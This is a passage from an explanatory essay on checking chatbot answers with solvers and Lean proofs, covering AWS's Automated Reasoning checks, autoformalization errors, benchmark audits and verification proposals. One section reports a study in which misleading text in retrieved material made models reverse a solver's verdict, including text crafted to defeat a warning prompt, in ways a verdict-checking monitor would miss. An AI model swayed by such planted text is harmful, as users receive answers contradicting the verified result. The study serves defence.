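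This measure is looser than soundness in logic because it tolerates some false approvals. A checker can also raise its score by approving fewer answers. One that approves nothing scores 100%, while one that approves everything would score 67% on this test, because two thirds of the answers are correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall.

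| Checker | Soundness | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 98.7% | 37.4% |
| ARc, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% | 42.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% | 50.2% |
| Three language models as judges, all must approve | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% | 52.9% |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 18.6% | 86.4% | 43.5% |
| One language model as judge, with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
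| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between sampled answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 83.8% |
| Approve nothing | 100% | 0% | – | 33.0% |
| Approve everything | 67.0% | 100% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

LINC scores higher than ARc on soundness, with one false approval, but it failed to produce usable formulas in 696 of the 1,689 cases. Logic-LM failed to do so in 1,149 cases and ARc in 5.

Most of ARc's lead in soundness over the three judges comes from approving fewer answers. The judges made 30 false approvals to ARc's 10, but they also approved more than twice as many answers. Discarding their approvals at random until 179 remained, as many as ARc gave, would leave about 14 false ones, for a soundness of 99.2% and a recall of 14.6%. ARc's precision is only two percentage points higher than the judges'.

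Another advantage of ARc over a judge is that its reasons can be checked. With each Valid verdict it lists the rules that the conclusion depends on, so another program can repeat the deduction. Since the deduction is exact, the ten false approvals must come from bad translations or mistaken labels in the test, barring a bug in the solver. Someone investigating a false approval can look for the faulty formula, whereas a language model's explanation may sound plausible but be wrong, as in the park example.

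In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It repeated the figure the following June in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). AWS did not name a test or formula in either announcement. In the test above, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy in the usual sense was 42.4%. The measure near 99% was soundness. The advertisement would badly mislead a buyer who took it to mean that ARc recognises nearly all correct answers.

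An and colleagues prefer soundness to precision because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. But a person reading an approved answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. In the test, about one in 18 approved answers was wrong.

That rate would be lower for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. If 95% of a chatbot's answers were correct, and ARc approved correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as in the test, about 0.6% of the approved answers would be wrong. This assumes that a chatbot's real mistakes are as easy to catch as deleted conditions and reversed conclusions, which An and colleagues list as an open question.

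### Why correct answers fail

Recall is low partly because the three translations must agree. When An and colleagues used one translation instead of three, recall rose from 14.9% to 28.0%, but false approvals rose from 10 to 27.

But even a single translation led ARc to reject 72% of correct answers. One likely reason is that a solver uses only the facts it is given, while people fill in the obvious ones. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, people who read books gain knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. LINC could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the formulas left out the fact that Harry was a person.

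Contracts contain many such gaps. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, used clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A reader might conclude that the recipient can't use it for purposes not stated in the agreement, but this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic. In 71 of them, earlier annotators had accepted a conclusion that follows from the contract only with an extra assumption.

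They then had five language models translate the clauses into formulas, and compared letting the model judge the formulas with letting a solver judge them. The solver was less accurate with all five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 74.5% with the solver and 83.0% without it. But with four of the five models, the solver accepted unsupported conclusions less often. For Claude, the rate was 3.9% with the solver and 8.9% without it. The models were supplying missing assumptions, which readers often want, but a proof must state every assumption it uses.

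### Revising and escalating

An and colleagues argue that a rejected answer is not a failure, since the chatbot can revise it using ARc's feedback or pass the question to a person. In regulated industries, they say, a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong rejection. A customer wrongly told that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest may act on it, whereas rejecting a correct answer only makes the customer wait for a member of staff.

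An and colleagues tested revision on the policies of six businesses, using rules that people had vetted. A language model rewrote each rejected answer using the feedback, and ARc checked it again. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Success depended on the first verdict. Within five rounds, 83% of Invalid answers and 69% of Satisfiable ones became Valid, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations did, and none of the Impossible ones. For ambiguous translations, they found that revising the rules was more effective than revising the answer.

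ARc itself judged the revised answers, so this increase doesn't establish that they were correct. Repeated revision also gives a wrong answer several chances to be approved. In a separate experiment on ConditionalQA-logic, An and colleagues allowed up to ten revisions and then had other checkers judge the results. The three language-model judges rejected roughly four in ten of the answers ARc had approved. The same judges also reject most correct answers, so this isn't strong evidence against ARc.

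Results on 14 questions that the documents don't answer at all show more clearly that revising an unsupported answer is much less likely to get it approved by ARc than by a language model. After the revisions, ARc had approved an answer to one of the questions. The three judges had approved answers to nine when the revisions used their own feedback, and three other checkers had approved answers to all 14.

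Vetting the rules helps as well. An and colleagues compared two versions of the rules for Ryanair's refund policy on 62 test statements:

| Rules | Correct answers approved | Other answers approved | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvetted | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| Vetted | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 | 100% | 45.5% |

The vetting took several hours. Part of the work was settling questions that no translator could answer from the policy's text alone, such as whether a passenger who flies despite a five-hour delay can still claim a refund.

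The improvement is large, but the test is small, and the people vetting the rules held out only about a third of the statements. A checker that wrongly approved 15% of incorrect answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving none of 18 incorrect answers. The vetted version still rejected more than half of the correct answers.

In the main test, ARc approved only about one answer in nine. Whether that is acceptable depends on who handles the rejected answers. A bank whose staff already review every answer would save some of their time, but a business that wants a chatbot to replace such staff would save very little unless the rejected answers could be revised successfully.

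### What a Valid verdict leaves out

AWS warns in its documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* that a Valid verdict covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student claims they are allowed to submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is fake, ARc may approve the claim.

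Comparing three translations is unlikely to catch this error, because all three models have to use the same variables and so can all drop the word "fake" and still agree. A customer could add a variable for forged notes, but only if they thought of forgery first.

ARc also takes the premises from the conversation. If a visitor claims to be 70, it calculates the price for a 70-year-old and cannot check the visitor's real age. It treats the document as correct, so it checks whether an answer is faithful to the document, not whether the answer is accurate.

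ARc also has practical limits. It handles only English, customers must split documents longer than 50,000 characters, and it may time out on rules with exponents. According to An and colleagues, a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. ARc returns its findings but doesn't block answers, so any blocking has to happen in the customer's own software.

### Replacing the solver or the rulebook

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, argue that rules written for a solver are too restricted to express many real policies. One of their test policies requires a support agent to escalate a complaint exactly when a customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. To check this, a program has to find the relevant messages in a conversation, recognise rewordings, and count them. SCOPE turns such a policy into ordinary Python code. The code sends narrow questions to a small language model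 and combines the answers.

With GPT-5.4 nano answering the questions, SCOPE judged 82% of the escalation cases correctly, compared with 56% when the same model applied the whole policy at once. SCOPE also borrows from adversarial training. While it builds the program, other models search for cases where the program's verdict doesn't match the policy, and SCOPE revises the program to handle them. Without this search, accuracy fell by four to six points on three of the four policies and didn't change on the escalation policy. SCOPE gives up proof in exchange for wider coverage, since each verdict depends on a language model's answers to the narrow questions.

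*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) also uses a solver but doesn't need a prepared rulebook. It checks the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, translating each step into a formula and testing whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a language model generates a premise to fill the gap, either from a source document or from common sense. Suppose a model writes that Charlie was born in 2005 and is therefore at most 18 in 2023. The second claim doesn't follow until VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth.

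Feng and colleagues tested it on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Questions | Answers that passed | Correct among those that passed | Correct among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

On logic puzzles, passing the check is strong evidence that an answer is right. In biomedicine, VeriCoT rejected three quarters of the answers and raised accuracy by only three points. A biomedical answer can follow logically from false premises, and VeriCoT relies on a language model to choose the premises. Feng and colleagues have a second model screen them, and on the tax-law questions it found 16% of the common-sense premises unacceptable. They conclude that VeriCoT can prove that the formulas follow from the premises but can't guarantee that the premises are true or that the formulas match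 the original text.

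## Whether the formula means what the sentence says

A solver or proof checker certifies a formula without access to what the original sentence was meant to say. Translation should be easiest in mathematics, because mathematicians define their terms and state their assumptions more carefully than people who write refund policies do. Translators still get mathematical statements wrong, and researchers have measured how often.

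### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

AI systems have used Lean to settle problems that mathematicians had left open for decades. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, credits Harmonic's system Aristotle with independently formalising and proving several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including Problems 728 and 1026. Lean's kernel has checked these proofs, so nobody has to search them for gaps. But to establish that Aristotle proved what Erdős asked, a mathematician has to read each theorem's statement in Lean, along with the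 definitions it uses, and compare it with the original problem.

Formal verification still saves a lot of effort, because reading a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof. But some statements are hard to formalise. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

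The software around the kernel can also fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean report success for proofs that had bypassed the normal kernel check. It affected at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A count of accepted theorems can be misleading as well. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a project in which the kernel had accepted 21 auxiliary theorems while the main target remained unproved.

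### How a translation goes wrong

Suppose someone claims that a shop can never make a loss, and a translator writes this in Lean:

∀ income costs : ℕ, income − costs ≥ 0

The claim is absurd, but Lean will accept a proof of the formula. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They include no negative numbers, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, and 2 − 3 equals 0. A correct translation uses the integers, ℤ, which do include negative numbers:

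∀ income costs : ℤ, income ≥ 0 → costs ≥ 0 → income − costs ≥ 0

Lean can disprove this one with an income of 2 and costs of 3. Other operations have similar conventions, because Lean gives every function a value for every input. Dividing 2 by 0, for example, gives 0.

In other cases the formula is too strong. If a theorem holds for every positive whole number and the translator writes ℕ without excluding 0, the formula also covers 0. If the theorem fails there, the formula is false even though the sentence is true, so no prover can prove it.

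A formula can also be too weak. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a problem whose answer is 129. The translation stated that some number n is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true and easy to prove but leaves out the problem's condition. Of 314 formulas that the system proved, 73.6% were true and non-trivial, but only about 43% captured the problem. The 43% is a rough estimate based on one person's reading of 45 examples.

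If a formula's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them and the formula is vacuous. ARc tests for such contradictions, but Lean's kernel doesn't, so it accepts a vacuous theorem like any other.

The hardest errors to notice come from background that the sentence leaves out. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem about vector spaces from an algebra textbook. The book explains earlier that its vector spaces may use either real or complex numbers, but the theorem doesn't repeat this. The Lean version in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, covered only the complex case. ProofNet's expert creators had accepted this version, and other experts later corrected it.

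Outside mathematics, even the choice of vocabulary is open. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives three formulas for "Every student passed some exam". The first treats exams as objects that a student can pass. The second treats "passed some exam" as a single property, so it can't represent which exam a student passed. The third adds grades. All three can be correct, but they support different conclusions. Brunello and colleagues argue that a formula can be faithful only relative to a stated meaning for each symbol and a set of background assumptions. Logic supplies neither, since renaming "Student" to "P" makes no difference to a solver.

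### What the audits found

One widely used test of AI provers, miniF2F, contains 488 problems from mathematics competitions and similar sources, each in English and in a formal language. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked the Lean version by hand and found that the English and the Lean did not match in more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, including 16 that had no proof as written, some because of a missing bracket. Many others were easier than the original, for instance because the Lean statement already contained the answer contestants were supposed to find.

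In a test of the whole process that an AI contestant would need, one model translated each English competition problem into Lean, another tried to prove the Lean statement, and people compared the proved theorem with the original problem. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but only 49.2% had both an accepted proof and a translation that matched the original. On a corrected version of the benchmark, these figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, so much of the gap came from faults in the benchmark.

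The audit also exposed a weakness in automatic grading. Developers had graded a translator called Herald by having a language model turn its formulas back into English and compare them with the originals. On the test problems, this method rated 97.5% of Herald's translations correct, while people rated 62.7% correct. Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem, which also gave the grading model many chances to approve a wrong translation. With a single attempt, the automatic rating was 49.6% and the human rating was 55.3%. The grading model therefore did not overrate Herald on single attempts, but its approval was much less reliable when Herald had many.

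Expert formalisers make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalised and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading journal. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the formalisations, which were fixed before release. In 7 other cases, the models found that the published theorem itself was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

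Programs can find some of these faults without any information about what the author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants, and found 398 defects with machine-checkable evidence, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. Dividing 398 by 10,000 doesn't give an error rate, because the variants share many problems. The count also excludes any formula that is true and provable but doesn't match the problem it was meant to state.

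### False steps that become true formulas

These audits mostly concern statements meant to be true. A checker for chatbot answers also needs a translator that preserves mistakes, so that the checker can find them. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translators do this, using 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems. A language model altered each step slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove or disprove every formula.

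If the prover proves the formula for a false step, the translator must have changed the meaning. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. In one example, a step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and correctly arrives at 45. The translator Kimina made x a real number, as it should. When the step arrived at 51 instead, Kimina made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumptions were contradictory and Lean could certify the false result.

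All four translators trained specifically for Lean had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, had the highest rate on the three hardest of the four problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training on correct, provable statements. Silent correction was far rarer among the four general-purpose models, which were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

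The measured rates are lower bounds, because the prover sometimes fails to prove a true formula. The false steps seem reliable, since a panel of three language models judged 97.8% of the alterations effective, and excluding the rest changed no system's main score by more than 0.01. But a good score doesn't show that a translator is faithful, because a system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would score perfectly.

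### Translating there and back

The simplest remedy is to have a strong language model compare each formula with its sentence. Feng, Mao and colleagues gave eight models 460 pairs of English and Lean statements, together with the surrounding text, and had them match up the phrases and label each match. GPT-6 Astra, the best at locating defects, found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty pairs, but in only 4.5% of those with more than one. A model can reject a faulty translation after finding just one defect, so these figures understate its value as a filter. More worryingly, when the researchers withheld the surrounding text from a smaller set, 85 pairs could no longer be judged, and the best model identified only 28.2% of them as impossible to judge.

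Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, leave the comparison to a solver instead. Their method has three translation steps:

1. T₁ turns the sentence x into a formula y.
2. T₂ turns y back into a sentence x′.
3. T₃ turns x′ into a second formula y′.

An SMT solver then tests whether y and y′ are equivalent. The experiment covered 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of rules passed at the first attempt, depending on the model and the type of rule. When a rule failed, a model diagnosed which step had gone wrong and redid that step and any later ones, up to three times. When Claude was the only language model used, this raised the pass rate for traffic rules from 44.7% to 85.3%.

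That increase doesn't mean the formulas improved as much. In 55% of its diagnoses on traffic rules, Claude blamed T₃, and redoing T₃ leaves the original formula y unchanged. Many of the failures were probably false alarms. One of the researchers read 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts, and judged 13 of the 14 that passed and 8 of the 11 that failed to be faithful. The sample is too small to show that formulas that pass are more likely to be faithful, although the direction is encouraging.

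The method also has a structural weakness, because the test compares y with T₃(T₂(y)) and does not use the original sentence after the first step. If T₂ and T₃ were perfect, every formula would pass, including the wrong ones. Suppose a rule says "Drivers must stop at the crossing unless an officer waves them through", and T₁ drops the exception. An accurate T₂ then writes "Drivers must stop at the crossing", T₃ translates that correctly, and the two formulas agree.

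Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions can go undetected. As a separate check, they used a small language model to compare the original rules with the back-translations. Across all their experiments, the model classified the pair as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. The model is unreliable on legal text, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

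### What agreement is worth

ARc avoids this structural weakness because each of its three translations starts from the original sentence. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct if the translators often make the same mistake, as a simple calculation with two translators shows.

Suppose two translators are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and each error is equally likely to be any of 20 wrong formulas. The probability that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that both produce the same wrong formula is 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.0005. When they agree, they are wrong about 0.06% of the time.

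Now suppose that half of each translator's errors come from sentences that mislead both in the same way, such as those with an easily missed exception. Each translator is still right 90% of the time, but both now give the same wrong formula for 5% of sentences, and the probability that both are right is about 0.85. When they agree, they are wrong about 5.6% of the time, roughly 90 times as often as when their errors are independent. Measuring each translator's accuracy can't distinguish the two cases, because it is the same in both. Agreement is good evidence only if the translators tend to fail on different sentences, and language models trained on similar text may well fail on the same ones.

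### Testing the formula directly

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) combine language models with two mechanical checks. One model compares the English and the Lean directly. A second translates the Lean back into English without seeing any comments in the code, and a third call to a model compares this translation with the original English. The first mechanical check, which is numerical, picks points in the stated domain and calculates both sides of an equation. The second, a vacuity check, takes a finished proof, replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one, and tests whether Lean still accepts the proof. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

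Mei and Douglas developed the vacuity check after a failure in their own project, which formalises a reference work on mathematical functions. One entry describes the zeros of a function, listed by absolute value, but the Lean version listed them by real part. No such list exists, because the function has zeros with arbitrarily small positive real parts, so there is no first one. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, but the proof compiled and every other method in the comparison accepted the translation.

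The numerical check can also catch false claims that were translated faithfully. One source claimed a bound on a whole class of functions. For the function eᶻ, the bound requires a single constant C with |z| ≤ C|z|² for all small z. At z = 0.001, C has to be at least 1,000, and smaller values of z require larger constants, so no C works. The language models correctly judged the Lean translation faithful, but the original claim was false. In the collection containing this example, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that had been labeled correct. Experts found defects in all 41, mostly in the original English.

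The combined method accepts fewer wrong statements than GPT-5.5 alone, but it also flags more correct ones:

| Collection | Wrong among those accepted: GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong among those accepted: combined | Correct ones flagged: GPT-5.5 alone | Correct ones flagged: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate-level problems | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
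| ProofNet | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The first row may be too favorable, since Mei and Douglas developed their checks on that project. Sampling points also won't reveal that a formula covers a smaller domain than the sentence, and many statements about limits or infinite sums can't be tested this way. The numerical check has no obvious counterpart for ordinary facts, because a program can't evaluate a claim about who signed a treaty the way it evaluates both sides of an equation. The vacuity check carries over more easily, because whether assumptions contradict each other is a matter of logic in any subject.

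### A grammar as the second translator

*FOL-Proof*, by Clark and Katz (2026), replaces the second language model with a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar uses fixed rules to produce a set of possible logical readings of a sentence, because many sentences are ambiguous. For example, "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book, or that they each read a book, possibly different books. An SMT solver compares each reading with the language model's formula, and *FOL-Proof* certifies the formula if it is equivalent to any of them.

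A hand-written grammar is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar models. On 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of which contained a deliberate error, FOL-Proof was right every time, while the best language-model judge was right 74.4% of the time. However, the judges were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how FOL-Proof would fare against current leading models.

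FOL-Proof certifies a formula if it matches any grammatical reading of the sentence, even one that few people would intend. It can accept "no student passed" as a translation of "some student did not pass", because the grammar allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence. When Clark and Katz tested formulas that language models had written, they found five such cases among 3,000 translations of the long sentences. These cases were few, but the two meanings are very different, and a solver would draw false conclusions from the wrong one.

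FOL-Proof also gives no verdict when the grammar can't handle a sentence or the search is incomplete. Clark and Katz used it to filter logic problems, answering a problem only if FOL-Proof had certified every premise and the question itself. Every answer was correct, but they could answer only 25.5% of the problems in one benchmark, 56.7% in another and 70.2% in a third. The benchmarks use simple, regular sentences, yet each needed its own settings for turning the grammar's output into formulas. Far more problems would probably go unanswered with contracts and news reports.

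### Reporting the result in words

A language model often writes the final answer, so it can misreport the result even if the formula is right and the solver decides it correctly. Huang and Deng (2026) studied this last step separately in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. They gave five openly available models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, small logical formulas and a solver's verified verdict on whether any assignment of true and false values could satisfy each one. The models only had to report the verdict. With neutral instructions, four models always did so correctly, and the fifth reversed 4 of 240 verdicts.

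The results were much worse when the material contained misleading text, as it might if a chatbot retrieved a document from an untrusted source. The models then reported the opposite of the solver's result in 295 of 480 trials, or 61%. In more than half of these reversals, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a monitor that checked only the repeated verdict would have missed them. A prompt warning the models not to trust such text reduced the rate to 14%, but text designed to counter the warning raised it back to 43%.

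Huang and Deng did not test leading commercial models, which may resist misleading text better. But their remedy doesn't depend on the model, because ordinary software can compute the answer from the verdict and print it without a language model. This works for a yes-or-no question, and fixed wording could also give the park visitor the number of credits to buy. If a chatbot explains the result in its own words, the solver doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct.

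## Which facts can be given a formal specification

An answer can be false even if a translator has turned it into the right formula, a solver has proved the formula, and ordinary software has printed the result. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. If a premise is false, the proof is still valid, but the conclusion may be true or false. Guaranteeing accuracy therefore also requires examining where the premises come from.

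*LogicTrack* (2026) separates the parts of a model's reasoning that can be checked formally from those that need judgment. For each step, it writes out the background assumptions that people usually leave unstated. An SMT solver then tests whether the conclusion follows, and a language model assesses whether the assumptions are well grounded. The solver's check is exact, but the check on the assumptions is only as reliable as the language model.

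### Where the premises come from

Factual claims differ in what could serve as a specification for them:

| Kind of claim | Example | Possible specification | What a proof would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical statement | 91 is not a prime number | The axioms and definitions of arithmetic | The claim itself |
| Consequence of a written rule | The fine for a library book 30 days late is $5 | The library's rules: 25 cents a day, up to $5 | The fine is $5, if the book really is 30 days late |
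| Database entry | Ana Ruiz is a director of a certain bakery | A copy of the company register | The copy lists Ruiz as a director |
| Empirical claim | The river rose above 4 metres last night | A gauge reading and a limit on the gauge's error | The river rose above 4 metres, if the gauge stayed within that limit |
| Vague or contested claim | The city is affordable | An agreed definition, such as a typical rent below 30% of a typical income | The city meets the definition, if the figures are right |

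Only the mathematical claim needs no information about the world. It is true because 7 × 13 = 91, and the main remaining risk is a faulty translation. The claim about the library fine is almost as secure, because the library's own rules determine the correct amount. But someone still has to establish when the borrower returned the book. ARc, for example, takes such details from the conversation.

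For the river, suppose the gauge showed 4.3 metres and is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres. The true level h then satisfies

h ≥ 4.3 − 0.2 = 4.1 > 4

The arithmetic in the proof is trivial, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the gauge. If debris had jammed the gauge, the proof would be the same and its conclusion could be wrong. The reading also doesn't show whether the river passed 4.2 metres, because the true level could be anywhere from 4.1 to 4.5 metres.

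A definition of "affordable" makes the last claim provable, but people can still disagree about the definition. A city where a typical household spends 28% of its income on rent may still be too expensive for a student. The proof is useful only to people who accept the definition.

### Listed, consistent and true

Databases look like the most promising source of premises for everyday facts, because they hold millions of precise statements that a program can read. But a database can be out of date. Suppose Ruiz resigned as a company director on 1 March, but staff did not update the company register until 20 March. On 10 March, the register still listed Ruiz as a director, so a checker using it would accept the false statement "Ruiz is a director" and reject the true statement "Ruiz is no longer a director".

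A database can also be incomplete, so a claim can be consistent with it without following from it. Consistent means only that no entry rules the claim out. ARc marks such answers Satisfiable. If a database of drug interactions has no entry for a pair of drugs, "These drugs interact" and "These drugs do not interact" are both consistent with it. A checker that approved every consistent claim would approve both, although one must be false.

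Some programs avoid this by treating whatever the database leaves out as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. It suits an airline's list of its own flights, since the airline knows every flight it runs. With drug interactions, a program would treat any unrecorded interaction as nonexistent, which could be dangerous.

A model can often avoid these problems by claiming less. For example, a dated copy of the register is enough to prove the sentence "The register listed Ruiz as a director on 10 March." Readers can then decide how far to trust the register. But a supplier can't tell from this sentence whether Ruiz can still sign a contract for the bakery.

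Calculations have the same limitation. *Grading the Graders* (2026) uses the term "silver ground truth" for a reference answer that a program recomputes, because recomputing "certifies the computation rather than the answer". A program that adds up a column of sales figures can confirm the total, but not that the shop made the sales.

### Sending each claim to a different checker

An ordinary answer mixes several kinds of claim, so a checker might treat each kind differently. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. A language model splits an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves, and assigns each to one of six types. An SMT solver individually checks the mathematical, logical and temporal claims. Five language-model judges vote on the commonsense, vague and probabilistic ones, with each vote weighted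 by the judge's stated confidence. The judges also take over when the solver runs out of time or can't parse a formula. Finally, the solver tests whether all the claims in the answer can be true together. For this test, it treats each claim that went to the judges as a single true-or-false variable, and a language model writes rules linking these variables to the other claims. The solver can then detect, for example, that "X is a small single-digit number" conflicts with "X is greater than 10".

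The solver uses the background text supplied with the question as its premises. In one puzzle, every guest at a party drinks wine or beer, guests who drink wine eat cheese, and nobody who eats cheese likes fish. Alan is a guest who likes fish. A model answered that Alan drinks wine. The solver found that this contradicts the premises and identified the claim to remove, and the model changed its answer to beer.

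Singh and colleagues tested the sorting step on 54 claims, some of which they wrote to be misleading. It sorted 94% of the claims correctly, and only one of the 32 meant for the judges went to the solver. For instance, it had to send "The team gave 110% effort" to the judges and "The score was 110 points" to the solver.

The second of these sentences is precise, but the solver can prove it only if the background text contains the score or figures that imply it. VERGE sorts claims by how easily they translate into logic, and a claim can be easy to translate even when the premises needed to prove it are missing.

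Singh and colleagues also measured what each checker contributes, using OpenAI's openly available model GPT-OSS-120B. The figures are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Questions | Model alone | All claims to the judges | All claims to the solver | Claims sorted by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles | 84.0% | 70.2% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard questions from many subjects | 14.2% | 13.2% | 15.2% | 30.5% |

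The puzzles include all their premises, so the solver accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and using the judges alone gives worse results than not checking. On the exam, neither checker helps much by itself, but sorting the claims doubles the model's score, although about 70% of the final answers are still wrong.

An answer can also pass without any proof. VERGE gives each claim 1.0 if the solver proves it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if it is only consistent with the premises, and 0 if it contradicts them. It averages these scores, lowers the result if they vary widely, and accepts the answer if the final score is at least 0.75 and the claims don't contradict each other. If the judges support every claim but the solver proves none, the answer scores 0.9 and passes.

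Singh and colleagues warn that readers may misunderstand the word "verified". They write that VERGE checks logical consistency, "not moral soundness or factual truth". A conspiracy theory with false premises but valid logic would pass the solver's check. Brunello and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their survey of translation into logic. Solvers give rigorous but partial feedback, while language models can assess any aspect of a sentence's meaning but without guarantees.

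### A slow model as the specification

Nobody can write down premises for every question that people might ask a chatbot, so a guarantee about a whole model would need some other standard. Christiano suggested that a second model could provide one. A proof can't refer directly to a human judge, but it can refer to a model of that judge. This moves the problem to the model of the judge, which has one advantage: it doesn't have to run while users wait for answers, so it can be much slower and more careful. If g is the slow model and f the fast one, the theorem would be:

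for every x in X, g accepts f(x) as an answer to x.

For factual questions, g might be a system that spends an hour searching for sources before it accepts an answer. The theorem would then guarantee that f never gives an answer that g would reject, but f could still repeat any falsehood that g accepts. Someone would also have to decide whose judgement g should imitate, a problem that arises in training too.

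Christiano also suggested building trust in stages through amplification, in which a weaker judge becomes a stronger one, for example by breaking hard questions into parts and consulting many copies of itself. Developers would begin with a narrow range of questions or a simple, explicit core of reasoning, and use verification to extend the guarantee from each stage to the next. This could work for a long calculation, because it breaks into small steps that anyone can check. It is less promising for the date of a treaty, because one of the copies would eventually have to look the date up.

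Christiano thought neither of these ideas was satisfactory alone, and he was also dissatisfied with the hybrid method that extends a judge's verdicts to impossible inputs. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the difficulty of specification still seemed to rule out verification unless researchers combined it with other methods. He thought a guarantee could in theory be carried from one model to another, but only with a great deal of computation, because most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification. Christiano answered that a specification somewhat slower than the model should make verification only somewhat slower. Shah suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take far more queries than training the model did, and that this ratio would grow in more complex environments. Christiano doubted that this holds for properties that are easy to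 satisfy.

For factual questions, Shah's objection is the stronger one, because stating only truths is not an easy property. If g needs an hour for each answer, checking a million questions would take about 114 years of computing, or six weeks with a thousand copies of g. A large company could afford that, but the result would cover only those exact wordings, and some of the answers would soon be out of date. Covering every wording would require a proof about the internal workings of both f and g, and current verifiers can't handle even all of GPT-2.

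### Proofs about the physical world

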